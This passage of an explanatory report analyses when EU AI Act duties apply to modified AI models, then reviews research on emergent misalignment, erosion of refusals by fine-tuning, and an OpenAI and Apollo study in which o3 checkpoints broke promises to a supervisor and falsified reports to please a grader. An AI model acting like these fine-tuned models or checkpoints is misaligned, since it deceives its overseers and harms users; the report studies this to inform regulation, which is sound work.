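One third of this is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the model on 5 trillion more tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent of the original compute. The company would need 50,000 times as much text to reach the threshold.

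Most fine-tuning stays far below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites estimates that fine-tuning sometimes takes less than 0.01% of the compute used for pre-training. The Commission believes few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

### When the original compute is unknown

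If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines substitute the compute level that defines the model's class. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

The table applies this fallback to the 70-billion-parameter model and to the larger, 2 × 10^26 FLOP model from the five example changes. It also shows the thresholds in the Commission's earlier draft. The token figures assume that the modifier keeps the same number of parameters.

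| Threshold | Model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP (5 trillion tokens) | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP (6.7 trillion tokens) |
| Fallback | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (79 billion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (330 billion tokens) |
| April 2025 draft | 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP (8 billion tokens) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (330 billion tokens) |

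The fallback is 63 times lower than the normal threshold for the first model and 20 times lower for the second. For a model just under 10^25 FLOP, it would be almost 100 times lower. A modifier that knows less about a model can therefore become its provider after a much smaller change.

Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate training compute. Estimating it is harder for closed models. The Commission's Q&A says providers must document computing resources for the authorities, but does not list this among the information they must give companies that build on their models. A developer that keeps its training compute secret lowers the threshold for its customers.

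A company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service may not know how much compute the fine-tuning used, since it may not know the model's size or which chips were used. But the company may not count as the modifier. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may be important in deciding who made the change, and with an online service the developer usually keeps the weights.

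### What a new provider must do

If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed, have a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers that release the modified model free of charge under an open-source licence don't need the documentation or the representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

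The duties are much heavier if the original model posed systemic risk. The Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, so the new provider must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so this deadline can come before the training ends.

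The new provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, for example because it is far less capable than the leading models. It cannot base this argument on its safeguards, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. This second trigger for re-review could apply to a later improvement that used little compute.

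Many modifiers would struggle with the duties for systemic risk. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers may know only part of how the original developer built the model. They would still have to assess dangers from the original training.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. This grace period probably doesn't cover a company that later makes a large modification to such a model. Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* advises that the modifier must comply immediately, because the Commission treats the result as a new model. Another law firm, Clifford Chance (2025), reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously, since the guidelines seem to avoid calling the result a new model.

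### The April 2025 draft

The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* first proposed fixed thresholds. A company would take on the ordinary duties if its modification used a third of 10^22 FLOP. If the original model posed systemic risk, the heavier duties would begin at a third of 10^25 FLOP. The consultation also proposed similar thresholds for the original provider's updates, but the final guidelines dropped those.

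For the 70-billion-parameter model, the final threshold is about 630 times higher than the draft's. Part of the increase came from raising the compute level that defines a general-purpose model from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had decided that some of the models behind the lower figure were research projects that didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The rest of the increase came from measuring the modification against the actual original model.

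The draft also had a rule for models that cross 10^25 FLOP only because of a modification. If the modifier knew or should have known the original model's compute, it had to add its own compute to that figure. If the total passed 10^25 FLOP, the modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for such risks.

The final guidelines have no such rule for modifiers, which leaves a gap. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. But the company added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third criterion and has nothing to notify. The gap exists for any original model trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still make a good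 case that crossing the 10^25 threshold is itself a significant change in systemic risk.

### Which computing counts

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines count as training compute only the computing that contributes "directly" to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, they count the cumulative total of nearly all computing that improves the model, including computing used to generate private training data that the company then discards.

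The guidelines don't mention rollouts, the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the compute used to generate them counts toward the threshold. On a narrow reading, only the training itself counts, because generating an answer does not change any weights. On a broad reading, rollouts are a kind of private synthetic data, so the compute counts even if the company discards them.

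The broad reading, which counts the computing used to generate answers, fits the cumulative total better. The guidelines' examples of computing that developers can leave out include training the reward models that score answers, but not generating the answers. For ordinary models, the narrow reading seems more natural because of the word "directly", although a regulator could reply that the updates would be impossible without the generated answers.

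Counting rollouts, the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, can push a company over the threshold and make it a provider. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. If the company trains on every answer it generates, counting rollouts adds a third to the total. If it generates ten answers of equal length for each one it trains on, the total rises from 6 to 26 operations per parameter for each training token. A reinforcement-learning stage that used 10% of the original model's compute with rollouts excluded would then use 43% with them included, which is above the one-third threshold.

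Merging is another difficult case. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute, but the guidelines add the compute used to train any merged-in weights to a model's cumulative total. If the same rule applies to modifications, a start-up that merges two models trained with equal compute would be counted as using 100% of the original's compute, which the Commission may not have intended. If the merged-in training doesn't count, a company could greatly change a model while its counted compute stays near zero.

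The counting rules favor distillation because they leave out the compute used to train the teacher model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which the best distilled models matched other models while using 60% less training compute. They recommend that regulators allow for compute savings of up to tenfold when a developer reuses another model. With a tenfold adjustment, a modifier would reach the EU threshold at about 3% of the original model's training compute.

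The guidelines' 30% margin of error is also looser than the limit in the April draft, which presumed approximations valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%. The test compares two estimates, so their errors can combine, and a reported ratio of exactly one third could mean a true ratio anywhere between 18% and 62%. The range is usually narrower in practice because a company that uses the same formula for both figures will make some of the same errors in each.

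### Several modifications in a row

Open models often pass through several companies. Suppose one company trains the 70-billion-parameter model further with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, 30% of the original compute, and a second company then trains the resulting model with the same amount. Each company has used less than a third of the original compute, but together they have used 60%.

The guidelines do not address the case where two companies modify a model in turn, each staying below the threshold but together exceeding it. If the second company must count the first one's work, it becomes a provider even if it made only half of the change, and it has to find out what the first company did. If each company counts only its own work, a series of companies could retrain a model almost completely without any of them becoming a provider.

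It is also unclear which version counts as the "original model." If it is the version that the second company received, that company's threshold rises from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the baseline includes the first company's training compute. Each modification would then let the next company use more compute before reaching the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate", so that companies couldn't avoid a threshold by fine-tuning in small steps. Counting the aggregate requires records, and Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, under which a business must be able to identify its suppliers and the businesses it supplies. If every modifier passed on a short record of the compute and data it had added, the next company could calculate the total.

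### Enforcement and the five example changes

The European Commission's power to enforce these duties, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, according to its policy page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third criterion or published a decision against a downstream modifier. Few modifications are large enough to qualify, so the lack of a published decision is weak evidence about whether companies are complying.

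Of the five example changes, only the insurer's fine-tune is a downstream modification. Training the developer's model on ten million tokens takes about 10^20 FLOP. Even the fallback threshold is more than 30,000 times higher, so the insurer would not become the provider of a general-purpose model.

The developer makes the other four changes to its own products, so this rule doesn't apply to them. If another company made the same changes, the answer could depend on whether it knew the original compute. The later checkpoint takes 10^25 FLOP of extra training, which is 5% of the original compute but three times the fallback threshold. The reinforcement-learning stage takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. If that figure left out rollouts, and the company had generated ten answers for each one it trained on, the full count would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the fallback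 threshold.

The prompt edit uses no training compute, so it could not reach the threshold. A successor trained from scratch is not a modification, so the company that trained it would be its provider under the usual rules.

### Whether compute is a good test

Williams and colleagues criticized compute thresholds before the final guidelines came out, but their points apply to this one. A compute threshold misses changes that increase risk but take little compute, such as a small amount of fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and companies can stop just below it or arrange their training to use less compute.

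Modest fine-tuning can also add abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models, including Minerva, which specialised in mathematics, with the models they came from. Fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original training compute in every case, yet they conclude that it can have a large effect on narrow tasks. They also argue that it rarely adds to a model's general abilities, which supports the Commission's decision to ignore most fine-tuning. But some narrow abilities, such as breaking into computers, can be dangerous.

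Pistillo and Villalobos also show how a regulator could choose a less arbitrary number. They use a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Since results vary by about 1%, they look for a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up to 15% and proposed it as the point at which fine-tuning would start to count towards a 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked.

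By the same formula, a third more compute reduces the error by about 4%, so the EU threshold is well above the smallest detectable improvement. But this calculation concerns average error on general text, so it can't be used to estimate how much fine-tuning it takes before a model starts answering questions about poisons.

The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. In the April draft it called compute the best available metric for legal certainty, and considered benchmarks too immature to classify models reliably. It argues that the high threshold lets most companies build on existing models without much regulation. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but has set no date.

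The argument about burden is strong. Williams and colleagues note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Neither regulators nor small companies could cope with a full risk assessment for each. The argument about certainty holds for the great majority of modifiers, whose compute use is thousands of times below the threshold. It is weaker for the few companies near the threshold, which have to deal with the 30% margin, the fallback and the unsettled treatment of rollouts.

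The threshold also suits some duties better than others. Compute is a reasonable guide to how much new data a company used, so it makes sense as a trigger for publishing a data summary. But the Commission uses the same threshold for duties concerning dangerous models, and compute is a poor guide to whether a modified model has become dangerous.

### Other ways to regulate modifiers

Williams and colleagues consider placing duties on the original developer instead. The developer could screen customers, monitor its fine-tuning service for dangerous data, and leave a safety margin in its tests for likely modifications. This would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would work poorly for open models because a developer cannot monitor copies on other people's computers. It might also lead developers to forbid harmless modifications, which would strengthen their control over the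 market.

Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and on lawsuits after harm. This would cost companies less, but victims may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused their injury. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including downstream risks in any rules for original developers. They would add duties for modifiers only if these measures are not enough.

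They also sketch how such duties might work. The rules would cover only modifications of models that are already regulated. A modifier would have duties if it knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. Those reasons could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. The modifier would have to register, then show either that its change had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had dealt with the problem.

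For the compute part of this test, they suggest starting with a "very high" figure, such as 10% of the level at which the original developer's duties begin. For the EU's systemic-risk duties, that would be 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the Commission's fallback. More importantly, their test, unlike the Commission's, would also impose duties on a company that deliberately removed safeguards with a tiny fine-tune.

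The weakness of this proposal is the word "knowingly". Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and a company that never tests for this may not know it has happened, so the rule could discourage testing.

A regulator could avoid that problem by measuring behaviour directly. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, describes two approaches. One compares the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The other uses indirect measures such as compute and the amount of data. The European Commission (2025) said that the work behind the series that includes this study informed its guidelines, which use compute.

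Direct measurement would catch small changes with large effects, but a company can do it only after modifying the model, and someone has to design the tests. A reasonable compromise would keep the one-third threshold for documentation and copyright, and add short behavioural tests for models with systemic risk, like those suggested earlier for GPT-4o and Grok. The original provider would supply the tests, and anyone releasing a modified version would run them on both the original and the modified model. Where customers use the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer could run the tests automatically. The insurer would then learn, with little effort, whether training on its ten million tokens of correspondence had weakened the model's safeguards. Someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards and releases it anonymously would ignore the requirement.

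## Experiments on how much a small training change can do

The EU's one-third threshold is based on the expectation that a company needs a great deal of training to change a model significantly. Experiments since 2023 mostly contradict this. Fine-tunes that used a few millionths of a model's original training compute have made it give harmful advice on subjects outside the new data, while fine-tunes of the same size on better answers did almost nothing. The amount of training matters more within a single run, as a study of OpenAI's model o3 shows. Most of the evidence comes from unreleased versions that researchers built for experiments, so it shows what a change can do but not how often ordinary updates do it.

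### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on computer code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o was a deployed product, but the fine-tuned version existed only for the experiment.

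Other groups have since produced the effect with wrong advice on many subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have also produced it with data in which each example looks innocent, such as statements of aesthetic taste. A company that screened such data for harmful examples would find nothing to remove.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a replication, illustrates how little training is enough. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 questions about money paired with risky answers. They capped each example at 2,048 tokens, so the whole set was at most about 12 million tokens. That is about the size of the insurer's fine-tune, one of the five example changes, and at most a few millionths of the trillions of tokens used to train such models.

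The team then asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another language model score the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply, even when the fine-tuning could alter only a single "rank-1" adapter, the smallest add-on the method allows. The number of weights a company has changed would therefore be no better a guide to whether a model needs another review than the amount of compute it used.

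Rao and colleagues also tested the model on a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign that it now complied with more of them. The fault appeared in answers to ordinary questions, so a re-review that repeated only the developer's refusal tests could have passed this model.

### The same training on different models and data

Domingues and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that can cause emergent misalignment, using the same training settings throughout. They then tested all 104 fine-tuned models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. The test has 3,202 items, but for each model they left out the items on the subject of its training data, so that a model that had learned to give bad medical advice, for example, wouldn't count as broadly misaligned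 just for giving more bad medical advice.

Their score measures how far a behaviour has moved from the original model's rate towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model misbehaved in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table gives each model's average over the 13 datasets. The last two columns show the changes in its score on ordinary tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, and in the share of its answers that made sense.

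| Model | Parameters | Mean shift | Ability (percentage points) | Coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 | 14 billion | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
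| Gemma-4 | 31 billion | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Every model was trained on the same examples, but the effect ranged from severe to none. Model size does not explain the differences, since the largest model had the second-largest shift and the two smallest were in the middle. The two newest models shifted least, which may mean that developers have become better at making behaviour withstand further training, but two models are too few to tell. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost competence, because a model that has become less capable also gives more wrong answers.

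The result for Qwen3.8 also calls for some caution. Because of the model's unusual architecture, the adapters reached the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Another method of fine-tuning might have changed the model more.

The control experiments are the best evidence on whether compute is a good proxy. For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same questions with good answers instead of bad ones. These fine-tunes used the same settings and produced shifts close to zero. Since the model, questions and method were the same, the content of the answers caused nearly all of the difference. A threshold based on compute would treat the two versions almost identically.

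The kind of bad data also mattered. Training on sycophantic answers produced a mean shift of 0.33, excluding sycophancy itself, which was more than twice the shift from incorrect financial advice. This is a reason to test an update like GPT-4o's of April 2025 for faults other than sycophancy.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's behaviour after fine-tuning depends partly on the original model. They could partly predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on a question from the original model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading that question. If such predictions improve, a developer could perhaps warn customers which parts of a model's behaviour are fragile.

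Domingues and colleagues ran each fine-tune only once, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance. They also used two language models as judges, though they checked a sample of the judgments against a person's.

### How a short test can miss a change

Their results are also relevant to short behavioural tests, which would be a quick way to re-review GPT-4o, Grok and modified open models. Most research on emergent misalignment uses the same eight open-ended questions as Betley's team, or an extended set of 56. Across the 104 fine-tunes, scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

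The eight questions were much worse at showing what had changed. Fine-tunes on insecure code scored an average of zero across the models, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Fine-tunes on bad mathematics answers also scored zero, although deception had shifted by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

A useful test therefore needs questions on each behaviour that matters. Domingues and colleagues used about 400 questions per behaviour, which is still little work for a developer.

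### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken these refusals even when the new data was harmless and the person training the model had no bad intentions. Williams and colleagues warn that other people remove safeguards deliberately, which can undermine rules that bind only the original developer.

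The 2026 results are more reassuring about accidents. Domingues and colleagues counted a refusal as good behaviour in four of the eight categories they tested, so weaker refusals would have raised the scores of the control models fine-tuned on harmless data, but those scores stayed near zero. Even fine-tuning on bad data changed refusal rates by only a few percentage points on average, from a fall of 6.3 points for Ministral to a rise of 3.8 points for the smaller Gemma-3.

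These findings do not disprove the earlier one. The researchers trained gently, with small adapters, a low learning rate and a single pass through the data. The answers in the controls were also examples of good model behavior, which may have helped preserve the refusals. The insurer's correspondence is harmless, but nobody wrote it to teach caution. A company that trains on it many times could get a worse result, and would have to test the model to find out.

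### What reinforcement learning did for DeepSeek's models

Reinforcement learning can change a model's abilities as well as its style. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an example in unusual detail. The company made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to hold a conversation.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave points for a correct result and for the right layout, then compared each answer with the rest of the group:

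advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, but it didn't show the model how to reach the right answer. If four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, the rest score 0, and layout doesn't affect the scores, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

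On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's score, when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. On the hardest problems in another mathematics test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Part of the gain probably came from learning to use what the model had already learned in pre-training, since the base model had no practice in answering questions. R1-Zero also wrote far longer solutions and checked its own steps more often.

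DeepSeek measured the cost in hours of work by Nvidia's H800 chips:

| Training | H800 chip hours | Share of DeepSeek-V3's training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, full training | 2,788,000 | 100% |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| R1-Zero, data and R1 together | 147,000 | 5.3% |

The percentages are slightly too low, because the figure for V3 includes some later training that the base model did not receive. They also leave out DeepSeek's trial runs on a smaller model.

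The EU counts arithmetic operations rather than chip hours, and by that measure the share is even smaller. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 512 answers in each. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached the limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training. The number of parameters did not change, so the training compute was also at most about 1.4% of the original. Including the compute used to generate the answers raises this maximum to 1.9%. The share of chip hours is probably higher because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

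By either measure, a company that did the same to DeepSeek's base model would stay far below the one-third threshold. Besides mathematical skill, which is not dangerous in itself, R1-Zero improved at programming and at graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, fields in which developers test for dangerous abilities. Unlike the fine-tunes in the misalignment studies, the R1 models were products that DeepSeek released to the public.

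Reinforcement learning also had side effects. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which reduced the mixing but slightly lowered performance. A separate reward for helpfulness caused a worse problem. As training went on, the model earned more of this reward while its performance at competitive programming fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

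### Early and late checkpoints of one run

Developers may assume that continuing a training run produces a better version of the same model. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The researchers were from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

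A model can score well in such a run by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the automatic grader checks for and producing that. The two strategies look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented memos, news articles and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the job.

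The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, the gap was also small early in the run and large later.

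The researchers repeated the comparison with purely stylistic choices, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints moved further towards whichever style they had learned the grader preferred. This trend was clear on some sets but weak or mixed on others, including a standard set of programming exercises.

The checkpoints' responses to documents that set OpenAI's leadership against users, with no grader involved, hardly changed during the run. This suggests that later checkpoints were not simply better at absorbing new documents, which would have strengthened these responses too. The researchers also tested the method on models whose loyalties they had set in advance. It identified the right party in most cases, but did poorly with a model trained to please users.

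These checkpoints came from a real training run at OpenAI, but they had received no safety training, so they were not the o3 that customers used. The documents in the experiment were also invented. Still, the study is the best evidence here that the amount of training can matter, because more of the same training pushed behaviour further in the same direction. One run is not enough to estimate a general rate of change per unit of compute.

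It also suggests that a reviewer could easily miss the difference. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints both wrote reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Only the comparison between the paired copies showed how much more the late checkpoint depended on the grader.

Such effects vary in size between models, as emergent misalignment does. Højmark and colleagues also studied two open models that another group had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one feature of style, this training widened the gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

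### Whether further training repairs the damage

A small amount of training might repair a model as well as spoil it. Rao and colleagues initially seemed to find this. After they misaligned their model with risky financial advice, training it on just 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the misalignment rate. The model then stayed well behaved even when they trained it on the risky advice again.

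The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and a second round of training on risky advice could misalign the model again. The original effect was real, but both the damage and the repair depended heavily on superficial features of the data. A developer that reports a quick fix should therefore show that it works with more than one dataset.

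Other teams have tried to prevent the damage during fine-tuning, for example by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Domingues and colleagues report that these methods reduce but do not eliminate emergent misalignment. Some remedies only hide the fault, so the model passes the standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts. A repair made by further training is itself a change that needs testing, in more settings than the one where someone first noticed the problem.

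## A developer's later versions of its own model: the EU Code of Practice and company frameworks

Under the EU AI Act, the early and late checkpoints of o3 that Højmark and colleagues compared would count as one model, even though they behaved very differently. The European Commission treats any version a developer makes of its own model after pre-training as the same model, but the developer must still keep its documents current and continue assessing the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice describes when a change calls for more testing, but lets developers set most of the thresholds.

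### One model from pre-training onwards

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model's "lifecycle" begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad view because developers distil, quantise and merge models in an interlinked process, so it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, concludes that the provider's own later work is "never a new model".

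The one-third compute threshold applies only to companies that modify another developer's model. If a developer modifies its own model with half the compute originally used to train it, the result is still the same model, but another company that did this would become a provider.

For as long as the model is in use, the provider must keep the technical documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy to any new training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, and do so more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions.

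The developer must also keep counting its training compute after release. Suppose a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a later reinforcement-learning stage adds 1.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP is above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the developer must notify the Commission, though another company adding the same amount of compute to the model might not have to.

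The rule has an odd effect on the grace period for older models, which lasts until August 2027. If every later version counts as the same model, a developer could keep improving a model from 2024 and claim the extra time for every version.

A successor with its own pre-training run starts a new lifecycle, even if the developer sells it under the old name. Distilled models are harder to classify. The guidelines mention distillation as one way of developing an existing model, but a student model may also have had its own large pre-training run.

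### Who signed the Code

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out what providers of models with systemic risk should do. Every signatory must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large numbers of people.

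The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and argued that the Code restricts innovation. DeepSeek and Alibaba, the Chinese developer of the Qwen models, are not on the list either. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

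*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, says its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers with the most advanced models. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many companies follow the rules on re-review.

### Lighter tests at trigger points

Each signatory must write a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework must include "trigger points" at which the developer will run lighter tests, with a justification for each. Under Measure 1.2, the developer can define these points by:

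- time
- training compute
- stage of development
- user access
- inference compute, which is the computing a model uses to answer
- affordances, which are what the model's surroundings let it do, such as browse the web

The Code sets no values for any of these, so one developer might test its model after every reinforcement-learning stage and before adding each new tool, while another might test it once a quarter.

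Developers can automate the lighter tests, which don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. They must also monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the tests, monitoring or incidents suggest a problem, they must test more widely or repeat the full assessment.

The Code does not clearly require a short behavioural test of the kind that could have caught GPT-4o's flattery, though one would fit easily into this scheme. A developer has to consider risks to public mental health, so it could decide to test for flattery. But it could also conclude that flattery is not a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models flatter people too.

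### When a developer must repeat the full assessment

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Independent outside evaluators normally take part. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a full assessment is likely to take a month or more.

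The developer must do all this before it releases a model, and put the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 makes this justification the baseline for re-review. A developer must repeat the full assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The Code gives five examples:

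1. One of the conditions stated in the report has come about.
2. The model's abilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute.
3. People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
5. New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

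The last two can require a re-review of a model that nobody has changed. An accident at one company could trigger a re-review at another company with a similar model.

If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before it releases the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time to finish them. For its most capable models on the market, it must also repeat the assessment and send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

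The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives only two occasions for repeating the full assessment, roughly the first and third examples above. It omits the six-month rule and the example about post-training, which are the triggers most relevant to retraining, so developers should read the Code itself.

An advantage of this baseline is that small updates are counted together. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable and how large a safety margin to leave for later improvements. If the margin is large, the developer can make many changes before the next full assessment is due.

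The Code also lets developers release urgent repairs more easily than the American device rule, which counts major improvements as significant changes. An edit that only makes a model safer does not undermine the case for its safety, so the developer can release the edit at once. When a full assessment is due, the developer must complete it on time, but a developer acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

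Users may learn very little about an update from this process. The AI Office receives the report almost unredacted, with a log of what changed and why, but the developer has to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California, by contrast, requires developers to publish a report on some modified models.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can skip some of this work if a model is about as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have been through a full assessment or have gone on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know the reference model in detail and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

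The developer then compares the two models separately for each risk, and the newer one must meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the newer model could cause the harm.
2. The newer model scores no higher on lightweight tests relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

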